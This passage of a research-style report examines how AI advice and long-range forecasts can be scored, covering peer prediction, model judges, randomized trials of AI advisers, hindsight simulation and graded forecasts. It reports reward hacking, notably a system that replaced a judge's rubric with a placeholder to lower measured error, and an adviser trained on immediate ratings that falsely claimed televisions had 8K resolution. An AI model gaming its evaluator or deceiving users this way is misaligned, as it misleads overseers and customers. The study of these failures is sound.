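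An early forecaster could also try to mislead the final one. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having enough people with fresh evidence report in between, and by paying the last few forecasters a fixed amount. They prove that honesty is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters interpret evidence the same way and that each holds separate evidence, with errors that are independent once the outcome is fixed.

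Both methods fail when forecasters share an error. Suppose the true chance of worse congestion is 30%, but every other forecaster relies on the same outdated port statistics and says 60%. A forecast of 60% has a Brier penalty of 0 when scored against the group, while a forecast of 30% has a penalty of 0.09. When scored against outcomes, the 60% forecast would average 0.30 and the 30% forecast 0.21. Scoring by agreement therefore favors the less accurate forecast, and training on those scores would teach a model to repeat the error. This is a serious problem for panels of language models, which learn from much the same text and, like Kota's resolvers, tend to make the same mistakes.

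Reciprocal scoring also has equilibria other than honesty. If every forecaster always says 50%, nobody gains by saying anything else. People who care about the subject may never settle on that, but models trained for many rounds on agreement alone might.

### Model judges and TASTE

The simplest substitute is to ask a strong model whether the advice is good. *TASTE* is one of the few tests of this on work where no outcome shows who was right. It uses AI safety proposals, and the best model scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for experts. It also shows how hard it is to collect reliable labels. Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference agreed with those of others 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgments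 they held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it further, to 77%.

The 77% is therefore a rough estimate of how often experts agree on clear cases. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater, so the two scores in a pair often came from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

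Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5, the best model, was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If its overall score of 60% came from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs.

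Fable 5 did better with more thinking, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. One reader commented on a post by Baig and colleagues, objecting that neither side had enough to work with, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance on TASTE. On 92 independent pairs, a judge who guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of what luck could produce. The benchmark reuses the same 50 proposals in different pairs, which makes the uncertainty larger. TASTE is therefore too small to rank the models, but it gives no sign that they are near the experts' level. It also cannot show whether the experts were right, because its labels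 are opinions, not results from running the proposed experiments.

How strictly a model judges can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell methodologically sound research proposals from unsound ones. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, recognized all of the proposals that experts had labeled sound after reading only the proposals, but just 5.4% of those they had labeled unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones. A developer who used the model with the first prompt to grade advice would approve nearly everything.

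Model judges do better when experts can write down what a good answer contains. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested several ways of grading essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. The best was to give the model one complete rubric, and in several cases this matched or beat people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria generally made the grades worse, which raises a question about five-part rubrics like the one for forecasting agents. The human comparison was a small pilot, and the researchers advise checking any automatic grader against experts before using it. For the warehouse, writing the rubric would be the hard part. Experts can list what a good biology answer must mention, but they may disagree about whether a cautious or a bold recommendation suits the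 owner. (The next section covers an attempt to help judges by showing them simulated consequences.)

### The objection that training rewards the look of good reasoning

A score that predicts accuracy in ordinary answers may stop doing so once a model trains on it. If the judge gives longer explanations higher scores, as the raters in the tournament would have, training will produce longer explanations whether or not the forecasts improve.

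Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports how this happened in commercial systems that rewrote their own instructions to raise a score. Model judges gave too much credit for neat structure and helpful comments in code, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. In another case, a system meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 each time. Those default ratings had a lower average error against the reference ratings than the judge's original scores (0.92 versus 0.96), so the system kept the change. Wahi concludes that optimization exploits a judge's errors rather than averaging them out. This is a field report on small test sets, without a controlled comparison, though it agrees with the experiments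 on faulty checkers in the last section.

Wahi keeps the judge as an adviser and leaves the final decision to mechanical checks, which can reject a change the judge has approved. For the warehouse advice, a program could reject an invented source, a wrong figure for today's rent, or probabilities that don't add up, but it couldn't determine whether to sign. Wahi's system also measures whether each change improves results on known cases, but few such cases exist for long-range advice.

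The rubric-trained forecaster is the best evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that training on the quality of reasoning must produce reasoning that only looks good. Its reward never depended on outcomes, yet its forecasts of real events improved. But it made only one pass through 680 training questions, and many exploits appear only under longer training. The questions also resolved soon enough for the researchers to notice any drop in accuracy.

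Because the markers identify weak explanations better than excellent ones, a more cautious developer could use them only to reject answers below a pass mark, with no extra reward above it. The model would then gain little by polishing an answer that already passed. It could still learn to imitate the minimum needed to pass, so the developer would need to keep some questions with known outcomes out of training and regularly check whether the score still predicts accuracy on them. If the correlation falls while the score rises, the model is learning to score higher without a matching gain in accuracy. This check covers only questions that resolve within months, and the score could still predict accuracy on those after it had stopped doing so for ten-year advice.

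## Trials and case reports on real advice and long forecasts

The *counterfactual problem* is that the warehouse owner sees the results of only one choice, so even when an adviser's forecasts prove accurate, she can't tell whether its advice left her better off.

Comparing people who followed advice with people who didn't doesn't reliably show how much the advice helped, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. Suppose an AI adviser adds €10,000 a year to the profit of any firm that follows its advice. Half of all firms have careful managers and would earn €100,000 without the advice, and the other half would earn €60,000. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the others follow the advice, the followers earn €102,000 on average and the rest earn €68,000. The gap of €34,000 is more than three times the real effect.

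Let *Y*₁ be a firm's profit if it follows the advice and *Y*₀ its profit if it doesn't. The gap between the two groups is

*E*[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | followed] + (*E*[*Y*₀ | followed] − *E*[*Y*₀ | did not follow]),

where *E* means the average. The first part is the effect on the followers, €10,000. The part in brackets is the €24,000 by which the two groups would have differed anyway.

A randomized trial removes the second part by offering the advice to people at random. Some people will ignore the offer, so researchers compare everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who wasn't. In the example, half the firms follow the advice when offered it, so firms with the offer earn €85,000 on average and firms without it earn €80,000. Dividing the €5,000 difference by the 50% who followed the advice gives the true effect of €10,000. This calculation works only if the offer has no effect on firms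 that ignore it, and the result applies only to firms that would follow the advice if offered it.

### Trials in a hospital and in small businesses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this method at a large public hospital in China. They randomly chose which patients could consult a chatbot before seeing the doctor, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month. Only 17% of patients with access used it. These users were more likely to be young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading.

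Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Dividing by 17% gives effects of 27 and 16 points for the patients who used it. Both changes match the chatbot's advice. When tests came up, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it usually attached warnings to medicines. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of legal liability.

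Because the trial was randomized, it shows what the advice changed, but it doesn't show whether patients were better off. To show that, researchers would also have to choose an outcome that measures benefit. Fewer prescriptions could mean that doctors stopped overprescribing or that some patients went without medicine they needed. Patients with access were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant, and some may have gone elsewhere for care. Chen and colleagues don't attempt an overall verdict.

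Profit is an obvious measure of how well business advice worked. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. The other half got a business guide, so that any difference wouldn't be due merely to receiving help. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, using figures owners reported in four surveys over two months.

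On average, the adviser made no measurable difference (0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But results differed between firms that had been doing well before the trial and firms that hadn't. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made the weaker firms do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss because the working paper's interval for the stronger firms just included zero.

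The quality of the advice doesn't seem to explain the split. Owners in both groups asked similar questions, and a program trained on the adviser's answers could not predict which group an owner belonged to. The average owner received about 24 suggestions and had to choose among them. Among owners of weaker firms without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the adviser raised that share by 11.8 percentage points. Owners of stronger firms more often picked ideas specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts. These comparisons were exploratory, so they only suggest a cause.

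A grader who read only the replies would have given both groups about the same mark, although their results went in opposite directions. Using the owners' profits as a training reward would be hard for the same reason. "Offer a discount" might get a high reward at one firm and a low one at another, and training would average the two unless the model had learned enough about each firm to tell them apart.

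Trials are also too imprecise for frequent use in training. Halving the width of the interval for the average effect would take about four times as many firms, or 2,560, and every new version of the adviser would need its own trial. A developer could instead have the model write two replies to each owner, send one at random, and reward the model according to the owner's later profits. Each reward would be very noisy, because a small firm's profits over two months depend mostly on things other than one message.

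Two newer trials, both far shorter than a ten-year lease, may show whether better models lead to different results. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) is a registered trial that measures sales and profits and ends with a survey in 2027. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered trial of a language model used as a mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala.

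### Good ratings without better results

Some trials collected both expert ratings and later results, so one can be checked against the other. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an AI assistant for clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care. They randomized 103 officers instead of patients, because an officer who learned something from the assistant would also apply that knowledge to the next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

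Experts who reviewed a sample of the records preferred the assisted officers' work. The odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the assistant. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant. The interval, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. There were only 196 failures, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

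Part of the reason may be that officers often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% in full and 57% in part. A trial of advice therefore measures the combined performance of the adviser and the person advised. This is the right measure for deciding whether to deploy a system, but a poor one for deciding which of its statements to reward.

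*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers' filter blocked those before anyone saw them. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the advised participants said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's.

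The advice may still have been useful. In the control group, 60% also reported following advice from their chat, so the trial compared two kinds of conversation rather than advice with no advice. Well-being is also a crude measure over so short a time, because someone who takes good advice to leave a job may feel worse for months.

Immediate reactions can also mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with the user improved people's mood temporarily but brought no lasting benefit. After a month, people who discussed emotional issues with an AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The University of Oxford reports that members of the public who used chatbots for medical decisions did no better than those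 who used traditional methods, although the models excel at tests of medical knowledge.

These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only ratings. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the two specially designed chatbots as more comprehensive than those with the third, and more of the people who used those two felt prepared. Participants answered a survey immediately after the conversation, so the study can't show whether their appointments went better.

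### Rating advice after seeing simulated consequences

If immediate ratings mislead and real outcomes take years, a developer can show the evaluator a simulated outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping advice in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation). A model advises a customer, the customer decides, and another model, the *world model*, simulates what happens next. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this simulation, and training favors the replies with better ratings. Under ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluator would rate the advice as soon as the conversation ended.

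Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating is a forecast, because the evaluator has to guess how things will turn out. The adviser can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating. An immediate rating reflects the benefit the customer expects, given what they believe after the conversation. A hindsight rating reflects the expected benefit calculated from the world model's probabilities. The adviser's words can change the first estimate but not the second, provided that the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

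In the main experiment, the adviser could see the price and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. The researchers scored each decision by its real value to the customer: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. The trained model told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

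The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people. Each participant got a requirement, asked one of the models about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
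|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have found no difference between the models. The effect is large, but the setting was artificial. Participants bought imaginary products to meet requirements someone else had set, and the models' replies were written in advance.

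People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they still couldn't tell how a purchase would have turned out. If an adviser talks a customer out of a good purchase, the decision scores 0, as if it did no harm, and the adviser never faces the consequences. The advice to "hold off on the Rotterdam warehouse" could go wrong in the same way. A simulation would have to show the owner what she missed as well as what she avoided.

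### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight generally reduces the problem even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. The adviser can't influence the world model's mistakes, so it gains nothing by deceiving anyone about them. That is an advantage over a judge who can be fooled, but the mistakes can still do harm.

Suppose signing a lease is better than waiting for 40% of firms like the owner's, but the simulator has it turning out better 70% of the time. An adviser that can't tell the firms apart will score highest by always recommending the lease, and will be wrong in 60% of cases without exaggerating anything. Running more simulations would only repeat the error, as would adding more wrongly recorded outcomes. An adviser built on the same model as the simulator may make the same mistake from the start.

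The shopping experiments provide little evidence about this danger because the simulator's task was easy: the product data included facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. To simulate the lease, a model would have to predict rents, delays and customers' behavior for ten years, which is the same forecast the owner wanted from the adviser. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with many stages and long-term effects.

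A developer could test a simulator on past decisions before using it for training. However, the records would show only how the chosen option turned out, so the test could reveal the simulator's errors about leases that firms signed but not those they turned down.

### Model judges that agree with each other and not with results

Another way to guard against a faulty judge is to ask several models and trust what they agree on. Schools are a good place to test this, because student learning is a delayed result that researchers have already measured. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models read transcripts of primary-school math lessons and rate seven aspects of the teaching. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts who had watched the lessons on video, and with *value-added measures*, which estimate how much more a teacher's students learned in a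 year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

The comparison used Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two sets of ratings put pairs of lessons in the same order. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If a model's ratings put 55% of pairs in the same order as student learning does, τ is 0.1. At 45%, it is −0.1.

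The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the experts. On many tasks their ratings correlated negatively with learning (a negative τ), so they tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students learned less. Models that agreed more with the experts did not match the learning results any better. Combining the models made things worse, whether Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous ratings or gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error, so a developer couldn't remove much of it by switching models or rewording the instructions.

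Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share a rough idea of good teaching from internet text, which contains very little real classroom talk. The measures are noisy, since a transcript covers part of one lesson and the value-added figure covers a year. But noise would normally push τ toward zero, so it doesn't easily explain ratings that correlate negatively with learning. The models also had less information than the experts, who could see the class.

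Nobody has run the same test on business advice, where models' training data includes far more relevant text. But the finding weakens the case for treating agreement between models as a sign of quality. If a developer had rewarded a teaching adviser for giving advice that all 16 models rated highly, training would probably have moved it away from what helps students.

### RouteCast and 21 companies

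Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, takes the final score away from the judge. In this system, RouteCast, a model proposes strategic plans and breaks each into steps, and a fixed program ranks them before anyone knows the outcomes. Every step has a cost *c* and a probability of success *p*, and success at the last step is worth *V*. The program works out the plan's expected value as

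−*c*₁ + *p*₁(−*c*₂ + *p*₂(… + *p*ₙ*V*)),

so later costs count only if the earlier steps succeed. For a two-step plan with costs of 10 and 20, probabilities of 80% and 50%, and a final value of 100, this gives −10 + 0.8 × (−20 + 50) = 14. The program takes starting probabilities from a table of comparable cases where one exists and adjusts them for the evidence, and the model can't overwrite the result.

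Manchuliantsau tested RouteCast on startups from 2012 to 2014, using descriptions reconstructed from public material from the time. Excluding five companies with mixed outcomes left 21, six of which had succeeded. The measure was *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Scorer | AUC | 95% interval |
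|---|---|---|
| RouteCast, overall score | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed rule | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| Model judge, company names hidden | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| Model judge, company names shown | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

Six successes and 15 failures make 90 pairs, and RouteCast ranked the success above the failure in 68 of them. The interval for its AUC includes 0.5, so the result is compatible with guessing. Each successful company appears in 15 pairs, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.17, twice the largest gap between rows of the table.

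The judge that could see names did better by seven or eight pairs, perhaps because it knew what had become of the famous companies. Even with the names hidden, a judge may have recognized some companies. Manchuliantsau's list of cases marks six of the 21 as recognized, including four of the six successes but only two of the 15 failures. A judge that ranked those six above the others and made no other distinctions would have an AUC of 0.77, higher than any scorer in the table. The test therefore can't show whether the scores came from foresight or from memory.

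The sample also overlapped with the cases used to develop the system. Manchuliantsau, who is building a commercial version, presents the test as a feasibility check. Even a much larger sample would not solve the counterfactual problem, because a startup that failed may still have chosen the best plan open to it.

Scoring the plans step by step did not help. The AUC changed by −0.144 compared with the overall score (interval −0.471 to 0.176), which Manchuliantsau reports as no detectable difference under a rule fixed in advance. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gave an AUC of 0.333, worse than guessing, probably because ambitious plans have more steps and so get smaller products.

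The formula also gives a plan a higher score when it leaves out a risky step, because the step's cost and chance of failure are no longer counted. In the two-step example, dropping the second step raises the score from 14 to 70. A model rewarded with this score would learn to leave risks unmentioned, and the owner would get a plan that looked safer than it was. Manchuliantsau proposes a program that checks plans for missing steps.

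### Several gradings of one long forecast

Some long forecasts are now old enough to grade in part. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and drew conclusions for national policy. It had no resolution criteria, so each grader had to decide what the forecasts meant. Comparing the graders' verdicts gives an idea of how much a verdict depends on who does the grading.

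The reviews agree most about the numbers, because the essay gave a rate of progress that anyone could compare with the data. It counted progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), it expected half an order of magnitude a year from more computing power and another half from better algorithms, together a factor of ten, plus gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Delisle (2025), in a one-year retrospective also titled *Situational Awareness*, checked these estimates against public data and found that they mostly held up, but warned that such work is noisy. A scorecard from mid-2026 also put the trend on track.

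Two people who graded the essay in 2026 disagreed about its clearest miss. In March, one chose the forecast that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, because the most generous count at the time was about $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't so bad. By July, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. So the grade depends on when the forecast is checked and whether it was about one company or several.

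The mid-2026 scorecard instead singled out the forecast that open-source models would fade. By then, freely available Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A critic objected that the very best models were still proprietary, which is what a narrow reading of the forecast requires. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about what "fade" meant. The grader chose the broad reading because the essay's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it. The grader also set a resolution criterion, two years after the forecast, by promising to reconsider if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models.

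The two gradings from 2026 weren't fully independent, so where they agree, both graders may have made the same mistake. Both did much of their research with Anthropic's Claude, and the later grader had read the earlier one's work.

Forecasters can also struggle to grade their own predictions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten predictions they had made seven months earlier, in January. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI-written proofs, the forecaster concluded that this prediction had failed, but on a closer look found that its wording made the answer less clear.

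The graders of *Situational Awareness* could score its forecasts, but not its advice. *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to lock down its AI laboratories. Even if every forecast comes true, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened under the opposite policy, and no trial can randomly assign countries to one policy or the other.
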